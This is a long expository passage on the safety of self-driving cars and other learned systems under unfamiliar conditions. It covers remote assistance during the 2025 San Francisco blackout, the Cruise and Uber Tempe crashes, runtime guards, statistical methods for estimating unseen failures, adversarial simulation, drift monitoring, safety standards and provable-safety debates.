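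Exchangeability lets us estimate how often unseen classes will turn up. Suppose a clinic records the final diagnoses of 1,000 patients, and 12 diagnoses occur exactly once. The latest patient is as likely as any other to have one of those 12, so the chance that the next patient has a diagnosis new to the clinic is about 1.2% (the Good–Turing estimate). To reach 90% coverage overall, the program can then miss at most about 8.9% of the patients with known diagnoses. If more than 10% of patients had new diagnoses, it would have to add "something new" to some of its sets.

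The estimate gives the number of patients who will have something new but doesn't identify them. It also fails at the start of an epidemic, when the next patients are no longer exchangeable with the last thousand. Extensions of this kind still need an assumption, though a weaker one than exchangeability.

### The minimal risk condition and remote assistance

The standard fallback for a driverless car is to reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE International's standard on driving automation. It means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk does not have to be the lowest possible, despite the name. A car can qualify whether it stops at the kerb or in a fast lane.

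The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum level of safety to the definition. Smith explains in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this affects how to classify a car that waits for remote help. A level 4 car on the SAE scale must handle its own fallback, while a level 3 car can rely on a person. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that simply pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not.

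In remote assistance, a person usually answers queries from the car or suggests a route while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That may be enough, depending on how often the cars need help. None of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey disclosed how often their cars need help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

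An invented example shows why the rate of requests matters so much. The average number of busy operators is

cars × minutes per request / minutes between one car's requests

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car asks an operator for help once every four hours, and each request takes two minutes. On average, about 8 operators are busy. If the cars need help at independent times, more than 20 will be busy less than 0.02% of the time, so 20 operators are almost always enough. But if something makes every car send a request every ten minutes, the company needs 200 operators. With only 20, it can answer ten requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 100 minutes and spends most of that time standing still.

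Plaut accepts that asking for help may become unworkable when there are too many agents per supervisor, and recommends that an agent act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing. But a car that does nothing on a city street can block an ambulance.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

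Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Signals began to fail at about noon, and Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

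During those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo noted that the total includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers, so dividing it by the number of dark signals would not give a failure rate.

Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, interviewed a passenger whose car drove normally through quieter streets but stopped a minute from his destination, at a crowded intersection where the traffic lights were out. He waited, could not reach customer support, and walked home.

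The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

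The city's records also show that firefighters had to move a Waymo blocking traffic near the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m., so there was some trouble in the first hours. The agency warned that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and that its staff, busy with the emergency, had probably left many incidents unrecorded.

A dark traffic light was a known unknown for these cars. They had a rule for it, and requesting confirmation was a reasonable precaution for a single car. The problem was that hundreds of cars became uncertain at the same time for the same reason, which even a thorough test of one car would not have revealed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

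Smith suspects that managing the queue poorly can make such delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also points out that if the blackout had cut all wireless communication, the cars could not have received remote help.

Waymo has since added an alarm for spikes in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. This should help in the next blackout, because one piece of shared information resolves the same uncertainty for every car, but it will not help if an earthquake or flood creates a different uncertainty across the fleet. At a city hearing reported by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised and agreed that the city relies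 too much on first responders to remove stopped cars.

### Runtime guards

Remote staff respond too slowly to many dangers, so engineers also use runtime guards, which are separate components that check a system's behaviour while it operates and override it if necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that safety should depend on such guards, and as little as possible on the learned parts.

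Bloomfield and Rushby start with the limits of testing. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to support the failure rate of one in a billion hours that airliners require. Aircraft makers reach such rates because they also understand their designs in detail. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can verify.

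A guard works best when it doesn't have to interpret a scene. If a neural network flies a drone, a conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A guard for a car may check each planned movement against the positions of nearby people and vehicles, which it usually gets from the same learned perception software as the planner. If that software misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path straight through them, even if engineers have proved that the guard works correctly.

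Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs. The stronger ones add a simple emergency backup that does not use learned perception, such as radar connected to the brakes. Such a backup is crude. If the main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the backup may detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a middle layer with its own perception, which could change lanes earlier "just in case". Nuclear power stations similarly use a limiting system to keep the reactor within safe bounds, so that the emergency shutdown system rarely has to act.

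The alternative is to make the learned parts themselves trustworthy through careful training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome that work but don't think it can yet support a guarantee. They acknowledge that their own approach also has a gap. Emergency braking prevents only some of the 37 categories of crash that one US study identified among human drivers. A guard also has to detect when braking would make things worse, which again requires some model of the surroundings.

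### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned, which included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

The Cruise car had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But its software only considered whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other. After the other car hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. It detected that something occupied the space ahead, began braking 0.25 seconds before contact, and hit her at about 30 km/h.

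Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided this collision either. It also found, as Koopman emphasises, that the car could have avoided contact by braking at the moment the woman landed. That would have required an almost instant reaction, but Koopman also argues that the car should have treated the events in the next lane as a warning.

The fallback then made the pedestrian's injuries worse. After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over, depending partly on where on the car the impact had occurred. It determined this from the object tracks from just before contact, when the pedestrian was low on the ground and mostly hidden from the lidar, with only a raised leg in view. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane. It would have made an emergency stop for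 a frontal collision.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off again less than a tenth of a second later, dragging the pedestrian about six metres at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

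Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. The car carried out a safety manoeuvre that would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. It was dangerous here because the car's model of its surroundings did not include the person underneath it. Stopping safely therefore depends on working perception, because the car needs to know where people are before it can choose where to stop.

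A much simpler check finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the mismatch put the car into a degraded state that made it halt. The check did not need to recognise a person, which is the advantage Bloomfield and Rushby claim for simple guards. But it did not act until 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Koopman notes that without the check, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

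Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) announced a software update that, according to the company, would have kept the car still. Koopman recommends a more general rule, that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every nearby person is, including anyone who might be underneath. That would normally mean waiting briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged designers to get cars out of the way quickly.

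A Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, handled the aftermath differently. According to the NTSB, it stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. The child had minor injuries and had already walked to the side of the road, so this was an easier case.

Having cars wait for a person after every collision would normally add little to the workload of remote staff, because collisions are much rarer than confusing intersections. During a blackout, though, a request from a car that has just hit someone could wait behind hundreds of requests about traffic lights, unless the operator's system puts it first.

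## Finding unknown failures and estimating how many remain

Cruise discovered the fault in its pull-over manoeuvre only after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Developers try to find such faults before release, and also need to estimate how much harm the undiscovered ones will cause. They can use statistics to put an upper limit on that harm without identifying the faults, but this takes a great deal of driving.

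### The rule of three

If the probability of a fatal crash in any one hour is p, the probability of driving n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n hours without a fatal crash, engineers can be 95% confident that the hourly rate is below about 3/n. This formula is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%.

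Dietterich gives one death in 10⁸ hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a self-driving lorry on a motorway. Showing that the rate is lower would take about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or 34,000 years, of driving without a death. A fleet of 3,000 lorries running day and night would need more than 11 years. A single death in that time, which could happen even if the design met the target, would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a RAND study that calculated that test cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles or more to demonstrate their safety.

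A message that Les quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list thread, compares this with aviation. Accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge its safety before any such record exists. Waymo's crash record likewise covers software that has already driven, not the next version.

The rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes, but software updates change the probability. If the 3,000 lorries get a new version every month, each version drives about 2.2 million hours. That is only enough to show that the death rate is below 1.4 per million hours, a limit about 140 times the target. Most of the software stays the same between versions, so the earlier hours still provide some evidence, but the rule gives no way to calculate how much.

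Cars that run the same software are not independent either, as Koopman told Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* and as the San Francisco blackout showed. They often share their surroundings too. For example, 3,000 cars that drive in one city for 100 days provide 300,000 days of driving but only 100 days of weather. If a failure depends on the weather, the rule shows only that it occurs on fewer than 3% of days.

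### The Good–Turing estimate

Developers also want to know how often something new will turn up. The previous section used the Good–Turing estimate for diagnoses that a clinic had never seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The formula is

M₀ ≈ N₁ / n

where M₀ is the "missing mass", the total probability of everything not yet seen, and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations. If 10,000 trips yield 40 kinds of surprise that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is about 0.4%. A company that makes 100,000 trips a day could then expect about 400 a day with a kind of surprise missing from the original 10,000.

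*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) examines the bias of this estimate, which on average is too high by at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points here. The assumptions matter more than this bias. Every trip must come from the same fixed distribution, which stops being true when the company expands to a city with snow. People also have to notice the surprises and sort them into kinds. If engineers log a sofa and a mattress separately instead of logging both as "furniture", they will find more kinds that occurred once. The 0.4% also includes both harmless and dangerous surprises.

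A system may also need more than one example of something to handle it well. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to cover everything seen fewer than a chosen number of times. The general Good–Turing formula gives the total probability of kinds seen exactly k times:

M_k ≈ (k + 1) N_{k+1} / n

Suppose 15 other kinds appeared twice in the 10,000 trips and eight appeared three times. The chance that the next trip brings a kind seen fewer than three times so far is then about (40 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 8)/10,000, or 0.94%. Developers could use this figure to estimate how often the car will need its fallback.

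### The long tail

Finding and fixing surprises one at a time works only if there are not too many kinds. Suppose that in each of two cities, 0.4% of trips bring a surprise. The first city has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 25,000 trips on average. The second has 400,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million trips on average. Developers fix every kind they meet, and every fix works. After 250,000 trips in each city, the first has almost no surprises left. In the second, developers have fixed about 1,000 kinds, and the rate has fallen only from 0.4% to 0.399%.

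Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that real roads may resemble the second city, in which case fixing failures as they appear in driving might never make cars safe enough. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The sample would probably not include a top prize, the outcome that matters most. Severe crashes are similarly rare and important.

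Many of these rare events are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person may be resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker may be holding a portable one. A car should stop and then go in the first case, but in the second it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A training set could contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs without including both situations.

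Koopman expects a long tail but has not measured one, and the Good–Turing estimate could help check whether it exists. After 250,000 trips, the first city's log would contain almost no kinds seen exactly once, while the second city's would contain about 1,000. Developers would also need fewer fixes than there are kinds, because one response can cover many of them. For example, a car that slows down for any unidentified object does not need a separate fix for each. Koopman accepts that developers only have to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, but he thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. He adds that retraining a car on a known edge case does not always fix the problem.

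### Searching for confident errors

Waiting for failures is slow, so developers also search for them. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a method that searches for a trained classifier's confident errors without access to its training data or internal workings. It starts from a pool of cases that the classifier confidently assigned to one class, such as "cat". A person can reveal the true label of any case in the pool, but only for a limited number of cases.

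The method first sorts the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then has to choose which group to check next. This is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. After checking one case from each group, the method picks the group with the highest value of

ū_i + √(2 ln N / N_i)

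Here ū_i is the average payoff from group i so far, N_i is the number of checks in that group and N is the total number of checks. The first term favours groups where checks have found errors, and the second favours groups with few checks. Suppose that, after 50 checks in total, one group has yielded 10 errors in 20 checks and another has yielded none in 2. Ignoring the cost of labelling, their scores are 1.13 and 1.98, so the second group gets another check.

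Removing errors from a group leaves fewer to find, so the method gives old results less weight. If a group had 80 unchecked cases when a result came in and has 40 now, that result counts half as much.

The main test used a classifier like the one in the first section, trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The search could check a fifth of the images confidently labelled "cat". It checked many white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the classifier tended to get wrong, and few white cats. The search did better than checking images at random, checking the least confident cases, or checking the images least similar to the training data. Across four datasets, the errors were also concentrated in particular groups, with an entropy 32% to 37% lower than under random grouping.

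Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. If the features can't describe them, no method can beat blind search. The search also covers only cases already collected, so it could find a white dog among those cases but not a disease that none of the patients had.

### Adversarial traffic

A simulator can create cases that nobody has recorded. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) started from recordings of real traffic in North American cities and altered one nearby vehicle's starting position, speed, acceleration and steering within physical limits. It simulated what the self-driving car's lidar would have measured, ran the driving software on that data, and scored how badly the car's planned path turned out. It used the scores to choose the next alteration. The altered vehicle could not cross the path that the human driver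 took in the recording, so a safe path always existed.

The table shows the share of scenes in which each of four driving systems has a collision within five seconds. The first system imitates human driving directly, while the others also detect objects and predict their movements.

| System | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% |
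| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

Dietterich's slides describe the result for P3 as a 376% increase in collisions, but a rise from 8.5% to 32.0% is an increase of 276%. Retraining P3 with altered scenes added to its training data reduced the collision rate in altered test scenes to 17.7%, reversing about 60% of the increase. Retraining it on difficult real scenes instead reduced the rate to 21.1%, so much of the benefit did not require adversarial scenes. Both kinds of retraining also helped slightly on the original scenes. Dietterich notes that nobody yet knew how much additional rounds of searching and retraining would help.

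These percentages do not estimate collision rates on the road. Wang and colleagues selected scenes where vehicles interacted closely, then made those scenes harder. Each system also had to plan five seconds ahead from one second of lidar data, without correcting its plan on the way. A real car replans continually, so it might avoid some of the collisions.

The altered scenes were also less effective against other systems. Those designed to defeat NMP made it collide in 42.2% of cases, but made P3 collide in only 14.0%. A new version of a system may therefore pass a fixed set of adversarial tests mainly because it has different weaknesses.

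### Bayesian search for failure regions

AdvSim finds failures but does not estimate how common they are. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) did both for a neural network that locates a runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used a flight simulator to vary the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and counted a failure whenever the network failed to detect the runway.

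Their method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts whether the network will fail in untested conditions and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round it chooses three new conditions to simulate:

1. one where the prediction is very uncertain, to look for new failure regions;
2. one near the predicted boundary of a failure region, to locate the boundary more precisely;
3. one inside a predicted failure region, to confirm it.

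The choices also favour conditions common in normal operation. After 333 rounds, 571 of 999 simulated images (57.2%) were failures. Sampling conditions as often as they are expected to occur in real approaches would have produced about six (0.6%).

The 57.2% reflects where the method searched, so the estimate has to correct for this. Importance sampling does so by weighting each result:

P(failure) = E_q[ f(x) p(x) / q(x) ]

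Here f(x) is 1 if the network fails in conditions x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how common those conditions are in operation, and q(x) is how often the search tries them. If the search tries a condition 100 times as often as it occurs, each failure found there counts as a hundredth of a failure. Moss and colleagues applied the same principle to the Gaussian process's predictions for a grid of 250,000 conditions and estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. Six failures in 999 samples drawn from p(x) would have given a similar estimate, but with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 1.3%.

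A sampling method that finds more failures can estimate the probability of failure less accurately. In an artificial problem with two failure regions and 90 simulations, sampling inside predicted failure regions produced failures in 71% of them, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 22%. Combining this method with two other ways of choosing what to simulate produced failures in 30% of simulations and reduced the error to 4%. A search that keeps returning to the first failure region it finds may miss the second.

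The estimate of 0.0058 depends heavily on p(x). Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles cluster around 3 degrees, and they acknowledge that flight records would give a more realistic distribution. They varied only two conditions and left weather and time of day for later work. Each extra condition makes the space larger and harder to search.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator is a model of the world, so a search inside it can find new combinations of things its designers included, but not things they left out. If nobody has programmed a Onewheel, for example, no search will produce a scene in which one crosses the road. Searching is still useful because 20 features that can each be present or absent give about a million possible scenes, far more than engineers could think through.

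Simulated drivers can also behave dangerously less often than real ones. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fitted to real driving often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent extreme behaviour poorly. Under a normal distribution, a deviation of more than six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of more than three. If the probability falls with the fourth power of the deviation, doubling the deviation makes it only 16 times rarer. Chen and colleagues found that a power law with one or two parameters described both human and automated driving well, including the extremes. Modelling extreme behaviour better would make simulated collision rates more realistic, but the simulation would still include only the kinds of behaviour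 built into it.

Moss and colleagues suggest checking a simulator by flying in a sample of the safe conditions and comparing the results with the simulator's. This doesn't check the simulator in dangerous conditions, where its accuracy matters most.

### Monitoring for drift

After release, developers can watch for signs that the world has moved away from the training data. One way is change-point detection, which an earlier section described. Another standard method adds up small deviations over time. Suppose a skin classifier reads 1,000 images a week and normally refers about 100 of them to a doctor. The clinic could keep a running total

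S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 107.5)

where x_t is the number of referrals in week t, and raise an alarm when S exceeds 40. In a normal week x_t is below 107.5 more often than not, so the total stays near zero. If a new camera raises the average to 115 referrals, the total grows by about 7.5 a week and the alarm sounds after about six weeks. A rule that reacted only to an exceptional single week, of 129 referrals or more, would take about 11 weeks on average.

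An alarm does not identify the cause, which might be a new camera, a different mix of patients or a new disease. Medical device rules partly determine whether the developer can then simply retrain the program. The method also misses changes that do not affect the count. One patient with an unlisted disease will not noticeably change a weekly total, and if the classifier confidently labels every case of that disease a mole, the number of referrals will not rise.

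### Near misses

Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, because both can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. They are also far more common than deaths. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night has one serious near miss every 10,000 hours of driving. The fleet would have about seven a day, so a doubling of the rate would be obvious within a few days. At one death every 10⁸ hours, the same fleet would have one death about every four years. But a change in the near-miss rate indicates a change in the risk of death only if near misses and deaths have similar causes. For example, an update that makes cars brake harder might increase the near-miss count while preventing crashes.

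Detecting a near miss is fairly simple when designers already know the hazard, because the car can record each time it enters the safety margin around the hazard. The car can also record extreme steering and braking.

The harder case is the one from the first section, in which a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the car records no problem. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss, because it depends on what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. Suppose two cars approach pedestrians at 36 km/h, and each passes at a distance of 2.5 metres. Each car needs about 12 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during a half-second reaction time. The first pedestrian jumps aside when the car is 20 metres away, so the car could have stopped anyway. The second jumps aside when the car is only 10 metres away, and would otherwise have been hit. If the software records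 only the closest distance, both logs show 2.5 metres.

When a pedestrian jumps out of a self-driving car's way, Judea Pearl's theory of causality provides a way to tell whether the car would otherwise have hit them. An analyst first infers the circumstances from the recording, including the speeds, the positions and the grip of the road. The analyst then replaces the jump with standing still, leaves everything else unchanged, and reruns the car's software to see what it would have done. Extending the car's recorded path would not be enough, because the car may have kept going only because the pedestrian had moved. The method also needs a realistic alternative to the jump, since the pedestrian might have stood still, walked on or stepped back.

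In 2025 Dietterich described counterfactual near misses as unstudied and proposed them as a thesis topic. Ignoring near misses in which other people prevented a crash makes a car look safest where people are best at avoiding it. Similarly, a diagnostic program's mistake can go uncounted when a doctor notices it and the hospital's records show only the correct final diagnosis.

### What the standards require

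The older car standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A car can also be dangerous when every component works as designed, as Cruise's did. ISO 21448 deals with this second kind of danger, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how it sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

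| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers aim to enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3. They look for "triggering events", conditions that expose a weakness in the system, such as low sun shining into a camera. Finding one moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and fixing the weakness moves it to area 1. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) says it is hard to estimate how often triggering events occur, because existing traffic, crash and weather records serve other purposes and the events can depend on one another.

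Nobody can directly measure the size of area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there is a heavy tail of triggering events, finding enough of these scenarios may cost too much, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe. The 2019 version of the standard added a section on monitoring cars in use. The paper considers this monitoring as essential as improvement before release.

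"Unknown" in this table usually means unknown to the engineers, while Dietterich's unknown unknowns are missing from the system's model. Madala and Do show that the two can differ. Engineers know what snow is, but a car trained only in a warm region may have no representation of it, so the car may not be able to handle every scenario its engineers know. A learned model may also respond correctly to an object that its engineers never thought of.

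UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. According to Madala and Do, the focus is on showing that unknowns are rare and that the company can learn from them when they occur. The standard does not expect developers to identify every unknown. It calls for feedback loops and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether the argument still holds. For example, if a safety case rests on the claim that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop, the company could count late detections on the road. If there were more than the argument allows, the company would have to revise the argument or the car.

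Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the industry's concepts of safety still focus on specifically identified hazards and assume that a person is supervising the vehicle. Traditional safety engineering relies on a human fallback, predictable behaviour and a complete specification before use. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that an AI system in an open environment may have none of these, and that the environment can change after the specification is finished.

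### Proving safety or maintaining it

Some researchers would rather prove that a car is safe than estimate its risk. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, argue that testing alone can no longer establish the safety of complex autonomous systems, and that mathematical verification can rule out large classes of bad behaviour at the design stage. The best-known attempt for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. One of its rules sets a minimum distance from the car in front:

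d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Two cars are travelling at 72 km/h, one behind the other. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². As long as these limits hold, the rear car cannot hit the front one if it starts at least about 40 metres behind. But if the front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs about 65 metres, and the proof that 40 metres is enough no longer applies.

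David Manheim defended this approach in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He claimed that, given certain assumptions, a car could provably avoid causing accidents, not that no accidents would happen. A critic replied that the proof describes a toy world, since real pedestrians do not follow its rules, roads can be more slippery than the car estimates, and the software can misread the layout of a street. Manheim answered that RSS does require cars to be able to stop at least 50 cm from a pedestrian, and that engineers can analyse braking and sensor failures by conventional methods. But he corrected his statement that cars following the rules would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong, changing "have" to "cause".

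Dietterich also replied to the post, writing that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A proof would require the car to quantify its model uncertainty perfectly, even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and he thinks no learned representation can guarantee that. Manheim agreed with this in general but not as an objection to his narrower claim. He compared the situation to software security, where programmers can prove that code lacks certain kinds of flaws, even though an attacker may still trick an employee into revealing a password.

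Another reader doubted that a simple, verified program could supervise a learned driver, because it would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove were safe. Manheim admitted that this was the hardest part but noted that most of the RSS rules require only checks on speed and distance. Those checks have the same weakness as the runtime guards in the previous section, because both depend on the car's perception software.

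Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and changed the title of his post. This settles much of the disagreement, since a proof with explicit assumptions can be valid without covering everything that happens on a road. But a regulator can't use the proof alone to estimate how many people the car will hit, because that depends on how often the assumptions fail. The death rate also includes pedestrians who stepped out illegally, even if the car broke no rules.

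In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which Dietterich recommends, the engineer Nancy Leveson takes a different view and treats safety as a control problem. A thermostat keeps a room warm by responding whenever the temperature drops. Similarly, the people responsible for a system keep it safe by detecting disturbances and compensating for them. The controller therefore includes the car's software, the companies that build and maintain the car, the regulators and the elected officials who oversee them. A new kind of vehicle on the road is one disturbance, but budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover are often more dangerous. Leveson documents how complex systems tend to drift towards higher risk as a result.

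Proof and control can work together if developers monitor the assumptions of the proof. In the RSS example, a company could record how hard its cars brake and how often the cars in front brake harder than 8 m/s². If braking falls outside the assumed limits too often, the company can increase the following distance. Monitoring works only for assumptions that somebody has written down, so the company also needs people to investigate events that the proof does not cover. Dietterich would keep the whole design process "on standby", ready to resume when such an event calls for more than retraining.

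Leveson's warning about budgets applies to these investigators too. A company that has had no deaths for three years may decide that it needs fewer investigators. But even if its fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove day and night for those three years, the rule of three shows only that the death rate is below about four in 10⁸ hours. That upper limit is four times Dietterich's example of an acceptable risk.

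## Self-driving cars: failures on public roads

Incidents on public roads show all three kinds of failure from the first section: something missing from the model, something not recognised, and something recognised but mishandled. These failures often occur together, and companies' explanations do not always make clear which one caused an incident.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h on a mapped test route, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's data:

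| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
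| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, which for a vehicle was normally to continue along its lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Unknown objects also had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. The woman was walking across the road, but with each new classification the software lost the positions that showed she was moving. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking in.

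Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk, although people commonly cross elsewhere. It could still predict such a crossing, but only from the person's observed speed and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day along about 150 metres of this road, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Crash records would not have revealed the danger, because they listed no pedestrian injuries there in ten years.

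The repeated changes of class were also a sign of uncertainty that the software did not use. McAllister and colleagues had recommended the year before that perception software pass on probabilities instead of a single best guess. The car also did not need to settle the object's class to tell which way it was moving, because its successive positions showed the direction. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after a change of class.

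The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, defined as a need for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very abrupt increase in braking. It then held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, began to slow gently, and hit the woman at 63 km/h.

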